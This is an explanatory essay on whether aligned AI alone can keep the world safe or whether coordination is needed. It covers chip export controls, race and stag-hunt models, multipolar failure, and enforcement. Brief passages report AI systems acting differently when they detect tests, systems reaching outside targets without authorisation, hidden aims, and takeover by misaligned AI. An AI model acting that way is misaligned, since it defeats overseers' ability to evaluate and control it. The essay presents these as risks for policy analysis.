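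This plan is more plausible than one company acting alone against the rest of the world. It doesn't need a secret operation or an overnight transition, and governments already have some of the tools. It doesn't require agreement with the most hostile states, but it does require a good deal of agreement among friendly ones, because companies in several countries make the chips and the machines that produce them. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the plan, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whom the coalition would deprive of chips. His argument may still be right, but his interest is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere on how well export controls work.

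The United States provided a test case on 16 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule to close a gap in its chip restrictions. American law already restricted sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia. In October, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented capacity abroad would make up about 24% of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

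National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of how much calculation chips can do. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts this at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. It also covers chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the operator later rents them to Chinese companies above the limit.

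Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status for the country.

The United States is enforcing a limit on its main rival without the rival's agreement. If the Institute for Progress is right and the rule works perfectly, China would lose about a quarter of its compute. That quarter may matter more than its size suggests, because it includes American chips that Chinese companies can't legally buy. But Chinese companies would keep the rest, so they could take longer to catch up but would still be able to build advanced AI.

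The rule also contains no safety test. Its limits depend on the number of chips and who the customer is, so it restricts a careful Chinese laboratory as much as a careless one, and it leaves American developers free to deploy what they like. Relying on it for safety means relying on the leader to use the extra time well.

The US rule restricting AI chips may make later agreements harder to reach. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day and said the measures ran counter to understandings between the two countries' leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China can also withhold supplies. It had suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option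 to contain chip row*. Still, the rule did not end the talks, at least in its first week. The same article reported that Presidents Trump and Xi met on 19 November and, according to the Chinese account, pledged greater cooperation on AI.

It is also uncertain whether Washington will maintain the policy. In an interview that week, Trump suggested that the United States could let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Such sales would be consistent with staying one generation ahead of China, but not with keeping it from being able to build a dangerous system, because a chip that is no longer the best can still train one.

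### Could aligned AI defend everyone?

If Dynomight's guardian AI can make an unsafe system's attacks fail, it doesn't need to rule anyone or restrict anyone's access to chips. An AI that can find the flaws in a hospital's software can also patch them and watch the network for intruders around the clock. In biology, it could flag a suspicious order for synthetic DNA, notice an unusual outbreak early and design a vaccine.

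Defenders start with several advantages. They own the systems they protect, so they can read code that an attacker has to guess at. If a careful company has the best AI, it can also let software makers use a new model for a few months before selling it to anyone else. Members of Amodei's coalition would add mutual defence, ensuring that they had enough AI for cyberdefence and sharing the intelligence it gathered. A guardian AI with a hundred times the compute of a rogue system might also outthink it, even if the two were equally capable per chip.

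Once a repair is written, people still have to install it. Suppose 20,000 clinics, waterworks and power stations in a country run the same faulty program, and 99% of them install the repair within a week. An attacker who works out the flaw by studying the repair still has 200 targets on the eighth day. AI could also help by testing and installing repairs automatically, but only if the owners let it change the software that runs their equipment.

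Defence is harder in biology, where Amodei thinks risks may soon follow those in cyber. He notes that biological attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and that the resulting catastrophe could be much worse. Suppose a pathogen has infected 100 people when doctors notice it, and infections double every three days. After twenty doublings, or 60 days, it would have infected about 100 million people if nobody changed their behaviour. An AI might design a vaccine on the first day, but people would still have to make it, test it and deliver it. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulators. Regulators move much faster in an emergency, but even the Covid vaccines took most of a year in 2020.

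Defences against such a pathogen would therefore have to be ready before anyone released it. Governments could stockpile masks, filter the air in public buildings and make DNA suppliers check their customers. Customer checks require cooperation from other countries, because a supplier in Boston achieves little by refusing an order if a supplier abroad will fill it without checking.

If attack remains easier than defence in even one deadly field, the guardian has to stop attackers before they act. That would require monitoring private laboratories and data centres, including those in countries that have not consented. The guardian's owner would then have much of the power of a singleton and the same opportunities to abuse it. Amodei himself warns that AI could infer the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available information.

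The plan looks most promising for software, where defenders can fix the code under attack, and least promising for disease, since nobody can quickly fix the human body's vulnerabilities. Even in software, it would give the world a chance of coping with an unsafe system, but no guarantee that the system would do no harm.

### Could aligned AI make agreements easier?

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a research organisation, argue that some uses of AI would help the world deal with the dangers of AI itself, and that people should develop these uses sooner. They include better forecasting, automated alignment research and tools that help groups coordinate. Automated negotiation, for example, might help AI companies find alternatives to racing that they all prefer, and commit to them.

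Negotiations often fail because neither side will reveal what it would accept. If the United States and China each told an AI mediator, in confidence, which limits on training they could live with and what they would want in return, the mediator could compare thousands of possible packages and show both governments only those that leave each better off. Secrecy also makes verification difficult, since a state may refuse to let foreign inspectors into a data centre that holds military secrets. An AI inspector could examine the centre's records, report only whether the operator had kept to the limit, and delete everything it had seen.

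Both governments would have to trust an AI inspector. If an American company had trained it, Chinese officials would wonder what else it was looking for, and American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese one. The two sides could build the inspector together, or test it together before using it. But a test that could rule out hidden aims in the inspector would be much the same as the test alignment researchers need for advanced AI in general. This is a good reason to think progress on alignment would help diplomacy, but it also means the inspector may not be ready early.

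A mediator also can't help when no deal is acceptable to both sides. If one government believes that it will win the race and that winning means control of the world, it may prefer racing to any deal the mediator could propose. The tools help most when both sides would gain from restraint but mistrust or the complexity of the terms holds them back.

Supporters of this plan accept most of the coordination claim, unlike supporters of the plans to stop or withstand rivals. They expect the world to need common limits and hope AI will make those limits easier to negotiate and check. They disagree with other advocates of coordination mainly about timing. If good tools are coming, they see less reason to finish the agreement now, provided the tools arrive before the systems the agreement is meant to limit. If both arrive in the same year, there may be no time to use the tools.

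### Can aligned systems still add up to a disaster?

The danger discussed so far comes from somebody else's unsafe system. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch argued that competition could also produce a catastrophe for which no single system or person was responsible. "Multipolar" refers to a world with several AI powers instead of one.

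In its main story, technology companies sell software that advises managers and soon replaces them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so almost every industry automates. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, too fast for regulators to follow. People receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to convince a court that anyone is being harmed. By the time people realise that these companies are pursuing production without regard for human survival, society depends on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

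Critch retells the story with different details, such as software replacing the engineers before the managers, or the banks automating instead of dropping out, and the ending stays the same. In one version, governments demand regular reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business and their economies boom. The stricter countries have to relax their rules too or fall behind.

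He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it keeps going if one participant drops out and it doesn't much matter who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not stop the automated economy, because competition would push another company into its place.

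Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the post that the companies' systems in Critch's story cannot have been well aligned with their owners. The shareholders end up unable to collect any profit from the companies they nominally own, which no shareholder wants. Christiano thought that good "single-single" alignment, in which one AI system does what one person or organisation wants, would basically resolve all of Critch's stories. If companies were giving up alignment for speed, better alignment methods would reduce what they had to give up, and more of them would choose the safe system.

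Critch replied that companies would not wait for alignment that good. They would deploy a system once it was reliable enough to give them an advantage over their competitors, which is a lower standard than being safe for a world full of such systems. Competition could also change what people want. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both mean to preserve human values. A group inside A comes to care more about efficiency, and its success makes A strong enough to threaten B. B then lets a similar group grow. No step alarms the leaders enough for them to act together to stop the process. In this story the technology remains aligned with its users, but they no longer care whether humanity survives.

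Christiano asked why the efficiency-minded groups should win. He and Critch both thought that supporting humans would cost little in the long run, and people who care about human flourishing can also invest their money and gain influence. Christiano also asked why American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate better than their governments do. A company that gave its discoveries to foreign competitors would do worse than one that sold them. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might charge each other less if both gained by it, and that groups with simple, shared aims may find it easier to cooperate. This explains how two companies could strike a deal, but not why such deals would favour companies that ignore human welfare, so Christiano's first question remains unanswered.

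Companies with aligned AI can still do collective harm without cooperating. Suppose 100 companies each have an aligned AI, and each could save $10 million by no longer having people review its decisions. Each company that stops the reviews also causes $1 million of expected damage to every one of the 100 companies, including itself. A company therefore gains $9 million by stopping, whatever the others do. But if all of them stop, each saves $10 million, suffers $100 million of damage and ends up $90 million worse off. If an owner asks an aligned AI how to raise the company's profits, it will correctly advise stopping the reviews. The AI could also point out that everyone would be better off under a common rule, but someone would still have to make the rule and enforce it.

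Critch wrote that the problem was "failing to cooperate on alignment" and that solving it took skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano replied that they broadly agreed, and he accepted that the ability to coordinate is a critical factor in almost any story of this kind. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, compared Critch's story with a similar one by Christiano. He suggested that the disaster would no longer seem very plausible if people fixed either the alignment failure or the coordination failure, or made either much less severe, and Critch agreed. Critch and Christiano still disagreed about where an additional researcher would do more good. Critch also thought that coordination among AI systems was a new kind of problem, while Christiano expected it to be very similar to coordination among people.

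Christiano's argument is a good reason to invest in alignment, but it doesn't show that one leading developer's technical success would be enough. His argument requires alignment that works well in companies throughout the economy and puts them at so little competitive disadvantage that they use it while competing with each other. If that disadvantage fell to almost nothing, this could happen without a treaty. If it were any larger, some companies would have a reason to accept a less aligned system, and there would again be a case for a common rule.

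### Who would enforce, and by what right?

A company would have no legal right or democratic mandate to carry out a pivotal act such as burning a competitor's chips, which is a crime in most places. Amodei worries that AI will become too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments, and wants checks on both. He points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Such a trust might stop its own company from doing something terrible, but it couldn't give the company authority over anyone else.

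States do have authority within their own borders, and Amodei wants the United States to use more of it. He proposes mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for models above a set amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate those dangers. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He compares this to how aviation authorities regulate aircraft. An elected legislature could enact the proposal through its ordinary process.

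Authority over foreigners is much harder to justify, as the November chip rule illustrates. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January, but the government issued the rule without waiting for the bill to become law. Data centre companies outside the United States now have duties under a power that Congress may never have granted.

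The way the rule was made doesn't help. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of a split within the government. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule took effect on 19 November, before the public comment period ended in January. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Malaysia or Brazil could make a similar complaint, since the rule also restricts what their companies can buy.

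A coalition would have a better claim, because its members would have agreed to its rules and, in Amodei's version, each would keep full authority over its own affairs. But some members might agree under pressure. Global News reports that a bill before the Senate would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

The states outside the coalition would have agreed to nothing. Amodei answers that they can join, and if they all did, the coalition would become the common regime that the coordination claim calls for. But his conditions for membership go beyond AI safety, since members would also have to renounce AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. Those are good conditions, but the Chinese government would probably see them as a demand to change how it rules. The coalition could then exclude the state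 whose developers it most needs to bind, even if that state were willing to accept every limit on dangerous AI.

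## Why might safe deployment be impossible to assure without coordination?

A state outside Amodei's coalition could still deploy whatever it liked. The same problem arises whenever one developer aligns its own system but can't limit anyone else's. If the coordination claim is right, this problem matters more than how well the leader does its work, because the world's safety depends on the least careful party that can build the technology.

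### What should a careful developer do?

Suppose a company expects to finish an advanced AI system within a year, and its engineers fear that the system may have dangerous aims. If the company deploys the system immediately, the system may cause a catastrophe. If the company waits, a less careful rival may deploy first. Even if the company spends the year on alignment and succeeds, the rival still has its own system, perhaps built without that work. Writers on AI strategy call this the deployment problem, to distinguish it from the technical problem of alignment.

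The company also has to decide whether to deploy without knowing how dangerous its own system or its rival's is. Training a model to stop behaving badly may only teach it to behave well when it is being watched. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that leading systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour. Good test results would therefore not prove that the company's system was safe, and it would be hard to persuade a rival with good results of its own not to deploy.

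This uncertainty lets companies flatter themselves. A company could make a respectable case for deploying a risky system by arguing that somebody worse would otherwise go first. But the managers of every company can believe that they are the careful ones, and if five companies reason this way, all five will deploy early.

Even if a safe system took only 10% more work than an unsafe one, some developers might not do that work. Most might do it gladly, but the world is safe only if all of them do, or if the careful ones can stop or withstand the rest. A small company that is two months behind and running out of money may decide to skip the extra work.

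### What is the "semi-anarchic default condition"?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a version of the argument that applies to any technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

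Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, but in this world anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If a government closed its physics departments to keep the method secret, the students would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. It could also confiscate glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city, some out of hatred or for ransom and some just to see what would happen. Perfect behavior by the scientist who first discovered the method would not have prevented this.

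The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's output for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for a world order with these features:

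- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch their territory closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate on global problems, particularly when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states pursue money, power or status, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

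If anybody could one day build advanced AI at home, it might resemble the easy bomb. While building it still takes a rich company or a state, another of Bostrom's examples fits better. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead left a 1% chance of ending all life, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted everyone to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler had a bomb project and would not stop for a 1% risk, so they might have gone ahead. They would have understood the danger and known which research would resolve it, but they would have had no way to make their enemy wait too.

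In most of Bostrom's cases, one party being more careful does little to reduce the risk. It could help prevent a pure accident, but only if less careful parties didn't soon get the same technology. Changing people's motives also reduces the risk less than one might expect. Bostrom suggests that if half the people willing to destroy a city with an easily made bomb no longer wanted to, the risk from technologies of that kind might fall by only 5% or 10%, because the other half could well be enough to cause a catastrophe.

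Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, advanced AI might not be a black ball. Someone who expects careful developers' systems to contain those built by careless developers would call AI a grey ball, and the hypothesis gives no reason to favour either classification.

### How do the risks from several developers add up?

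Suppose each developer has some probability of causing a catastrophe, and write pᵢ for the probability of developer number i. The world escapes only if every developer avoids failure. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, and the failures are independent of one another, the total risk from n developers is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If five developers each have a 10% chance of failure, the chance that all of them avoid it is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the total risk is 41%. If the leader then cuts its own risk from 10% to 1%, the total falls only to 35%, and cutting it to zero would still leave the total at 34%.

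| Risk from each developer | Total risk |
| --- | --- |
| Five at 10% | 41% |
| One at 1%, four at 10% | 35% |
| Four at 1%, one at 10% | 14% |
| Five at 1% | 5% |

Bringing the other four developers up to the leader's standard reduces the total risk far more than making the leader perfectly safe. The number of developers also affects how safe each must be. To keep the total below 5%, a government would need each of five developers to stay at about 1%, but each of twenty to stay at about a quarter of 1%. A developer that inspectors cannot reach might be very safe, but nobody could quantify its risk, so nobody could assure that the total is below 5%.

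The 10% figure is invented, and a developer's estimate of its own risk deserves some suspicion. In 2026, systems from more than one developer reached outside targets without authorisation.

Both assumptions behind the formula are also open to challenge. One failure may not be enough, because defences could contain some unsafe systems. If they contained three failures in four, each of the five developers would contribute 2.5% instead of 10%, and the total would drop from 41% to 12%, or to 10% with the leader's improvement. If the leader itself supplies the defences, it reduces the total by more than the formula predicts, because it lowers every developer's figure, not just its own.

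Failures may not be independent either. Developers use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so they could all miss the same flaw. In an extreme case, the only danger is a 10% chance that a single hidden flaw ruins all five systems. The total risk is then 10%, however many developers there are. A leading developer who found the flaw and published a fix would remove the danger for everyone, if they all installed it. The technical-success claim seems much more plausible in this case.

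But developers also affect each other through competition, which can raise the total risk. If a race leads each of the five to double its risk from 10% to 20%, the total rises from 41% to 67%. Whether they would do this depends on what they stand to gain, which the formula leaves out.

### Why would developers who can be safe take risks?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a race between teams. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

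A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe if it accepts the trade-off, and that the race ends when somebody wins, so a careless team that finishes later can't undo a safe result. Disasters still occur in the model, even though both assumptions favour the technical-success claim.

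Suppose everybody knows everybody's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), the chance that the leader succeeds multiplied by what that success is worth to a rival. The second team therefore gains by cutting its safety and overtaking when:

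s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, because a higher one would tempt the second team to overtake. If Δ/e is greater than 1, the leader chooses 1, which is complete safety.

If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and e, which measures how much the teams mind losing, is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. At e = 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk is 40%. At e = 0.2, the risk is zero. The lead and the technology are the same in all three cases. This suggests that the teams could reduce the danger without agreeing on any safety rule, by making defeat easier to bear. Armstrong and colleagues propose building trust, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects.

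The size of the lead depends partly on the number of teams. The model draws each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and μ. With more teams in the same range, the best two tend to be closer together, and the average gap between them is μ/(n + 1). Complete safety costs one unit of capability, so if μ is 2, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as half the whole range. For that value and the highest enmity, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

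| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in all three rows, but they don't always do so when teams know only their own capability. If e is 0.5 and μ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%, but if μ is 5, it lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. In that setting, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

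The table also contains the paper's most surprising result, that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a clear reason to cut precautions, while a team that doesn't know anyone's capability has to weigh a certain loss of safety against a small chance that the cut decides the race. In this model, such ignorance is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability or knowing everyone's. But knowing everyone's can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity between teams is low and precautions slow them down a lot.

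This is a problem for supporters of an agreement with inspections, because inspectors who published how close each country was to advanced AI before any limits applied might speed up the race. Armstrong and colleagues recognise, however, that secrecy makes trust and agreement harder. An inspection system might avoid both problems by reporting whether each party had kept to the limits but not who was ahead.

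Alignment research also helps in the model because it can reduce how much safety precautions slow a team down, which has the same effect as a larger μ. With two teams at the highest enmity who know each other's capabilities, the risk is 67% when μ is 1, 23% when it is 4 and 10% when it is 10. So a technical advance can remove most of the danger without any agreement. Some danger remains because the two teams will sometimes be almost level, and then even a small advantage from skimping on safety can decide the race.

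The figures show the direction of each effect, but they aren't forecasts. Real developers don't make one choice and then wait for the result, and they can't know how much safety a given precaution adds. They also don't all dislike each other equally. The model excludes enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, and including it would make the results worse.

### Can restraint hold without somebody to enforce it?

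*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents a later and simpler model in which the race is no longer inevitable. Two countries can each race or hold back. The paper begins with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. These payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice for each country whatever the other does, even though both do better if neither races than if both do.

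The authors then lower the payoff for both countries racing from 2 to 1, because they think a race would make several catastrophes more likely. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because the two countries could cooperate on safety and enjoy the benefits.

With these payoffs, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, since it gets 5 instead of 3. A country that expects its rival to race should still race, since it gets 1 instead of 0. This is now a stag hunt, in which either mutual restraint or mutual racing can last once both sides expect it. If the numbers are taken literally, restraint is the better choice when the chance that the rival races is below two in three, but the authors warn readers to trust only the order of the payoffs.

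After the first two changes, racing is still never the worse choice, since it scores the same if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and more if the rival races (1 against 0). Restraint becomes attractive only with the third change, which makes mutual restraint worth more than racing while the rival holds back. Somebody who thinks that cooperation with China would bring few benefits, or that victory would bring enormous ones, can reject that change and still favor racing. The model clarifies what the two sides disagree about, but it can't be used to settle who is right.

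### How long does a lead last?

A long lead would let a careful developer prioritize safety, as a large Δ does in the race model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China by about six months, which is short by historical standards. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and that it would have needed only another year or two without them.

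Spies could do more for an AI project than for a nuclear weapons project. A thief who steals a bomb design still has to produce the plutonium, but one who steals model weights has the finished product and needs only the chips and skill to run it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can stop a determined attack by a leading state. The companies couldn't reach level four or five with a few months' work.

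A rival may not need to steal the weights, because it can pay for ordinary access to the leader's model and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation. Some companies also publish their weights for anyone to download. If each improvement takes more computing power than the last, extending the lead costs more than following.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that automated AI research could make the lead grow quickly, but doubt that this would help the leader much. They argue that a developer moving that fast would be more likely to lose control of its systems, and that a country that has lost control of its AI can't use its lead. Better AI could also strengthen the leader's defences against theft. They leave the question open.

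Short leads matter for the many-developers calculation because the number of parties able to cause a catastrophe would start to rise soon after the first success. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Many of these projects may never come close to succeeding. But Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, at which point a small budget would no longer stop a project.

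### Is the race worth winning?

Someone could accept all this and still conclude that their own country should get there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this would be a mistake even from a purely selfish point of view. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- A misaligned system could take power from people.
- The owner of an aligned system could use it to dominate everyone else.
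- A country could start a war to stop a rival from winning.
- A series of rapid disruptions could weaken societies until they collapse.
- People could hand over power to AI bit by bit because competition pushes them to, even though each system does what its user wants.

Alignment by itself removes only the first. The authors accept that aligned AI may help with the others, but dealing with them also takes laws, diplomacy and institutional changes. A race leaves less time for all of these, and parliaments can't speed up their deliberations tenfold to match the laboratories.

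The paper doesn't say how likely each catastrophe is, so its list doesn't show how much danger would remain if AI systems were aligned. If misaligned systems accounted for nine-tenths of the risk, aligning them would leave only a tenth. The argument does show that a winner with a perfectly aligned system could still face a disaster, including a war that its own victory provoked.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that appear to be doing harmless work. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and either country might take a similar risk if it believed the other was about to gain permanent dominance. Taiwan makes war more likely because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and the two countries might already fight over it.

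The paper's other two dangers are losing the race to a rival and losing control of the technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would reduce the danger of losing control, since the United States could use part of the lead to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. They also doubt that China is trying to race at all. If it isn't, an American sprint might push it to start. They point to Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that it has not consistently raced either. The November rule on rented chips has since tightened those controls.

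Careful, honest developers can also cause a disaster through what the paper calls the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose five companies test the same dangerous design, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If each company decides for itself whether to deploy, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 67%. If they agree to deploy only when at least three of the five approve, the chance of a mistaken deployment falls to about 6%.

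The paper also describes the reverse of the curse. If one state works out how to align its systems and shares the method, others are likely to adopt it, because no state gains from a rival losing control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to expect alignment to spread to some extent without a treaty. How far it spreads would depend on how much performance states must give up for safety. Permissive action links take little away from a weapon's military value, but states would be less willing to adopt a method that made their AI systems slower or less capable, especially if they thought they were losing.

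### What use is coordination if nobody can align the systems?

One reply to the coordination claim is that alignment comes first, because even a perfect agreement on how to deploy advanced AI would be useless if nobody knew how to make it safe. Every developer could sign the same rules and admit the same inspectors, and still fail in the same way. If any such system had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, reducing the number of developers from five to one would still leave the risk at 90%.

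An agreement can also stop developers from deploying anything until they know how to do it safely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this with a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's safety range covers the systems it knows how to handle safely, and its capability frontier is the most capable system it has built or deployed. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. Tests can show that the frontier is about to leave the range, but a company whose rival is a month behind may deploy anyway for fear of losing its lead.

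Much technical safety research consists of such tests, including checks for dangerous abilities and audits for hidden aims. So the technical work that is supposed to make coordination unnecessary depends considerably on developers being able to hold back deployment.

Supporters of racing respond that slowing AI down would also slow alignment, because alignment researchers need advanced systems to study and may also need them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that slower progress gives researchers more time with each generation of systems. Suppose researchers need nine months of work on one generation to learn how to align the next. They would finish in time if a new generation arrived every twelve months, but not if racing shortened the interval to six.

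The example assumes that a month of research achieves the same amount in both cases. But a race might bring so much money and computing power into AI that safety researchers could do nine months' work in six. The paper argues the opposite, that competition would draw people and computing power into making systems more capable. That seems more likely, but the argument rests on reasoning about incentives, not on data about where the money goes.

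An agreement to halt development also gets harder to maintain over time. Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so more developers become able to build the forbidden system. Suppose five could build it when the halt begins and fifty could when the halt breaks down ten years later. Even if research had cut each developer's risk from 10% to 1%, the total risk from fifty would be about 39%, almost the same as the 41% from the original five. A halt therefore helps only if people use the time well. Unless the halt is permanent, supporters of the coordination claim need alignment to succeed eventually and to become cheap enough for every developer to use.

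### What does this view ask of institutions?

An agreement of this kind would have to bind everyone who can build advanced AI. That could be only a few developers at first, and binding five developers in two countries would be much easier than binding everybody with a computer. Bostrom points out that governments must both agree to the rules and be able to police their own laboratories, since either achieves little without the other. The parties would also need verification, because a country in a stag hunt holds back only if it expects the others to do the same.

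Finally, somebody would need the power to stop a deployment before it happens. A fine would not deter a government that expects to rule the world before it has to pay, and copies of a deployed system may be impossible to recall. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that enforcement would have to be very strong, perhaps reacting even to small breaches, and that few people have made concrete proposals for it. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but these usually take effect slowly.

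These powers could also become dangerous. To illustrate how far preventive policing might go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts an officer, who can send a drone or a police unit. He says almost nothing about the system's drawbacks but warns readers not to conclude that they are small. A government could use such a system against its opponents as easily as against terrorists.

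Enforcing limits on advanced AI would not require mass surveillance while developers still need large data centres, which are much easier to find than individuals working with everyday materials. But if better algorithms eventually let people build advanced AI on ordinary computers, governments would have to watch far more people or accept that they could no longer enforce the limits.

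## What would it take to enforce limits on everyone?

A coalition that wanted to limit advanced AI could try to control the data, ideas or computing power that go into it. Data and ideas are hard to control because anyone can copy a file, and researchers can take their knowledge of training methods to another country. Computing power depends on chips, which are physical objects. The best chips are expensive and come from very few factories, so most proposals start with them.

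### Why do the proposals focus on chips?

Training a model with a trillion parameters takes tens of thousands of chips. They have to work as one system because, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, every chip must share its results with all the others before the next step of training can begin. Such a system needs a large building, heavy cooling equipment and a lot of electricity, which makes it hard to hide.

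Chip production also depends on very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. Governments with authority over these firms could track every new chip from the factory to the data centre, or halt production.

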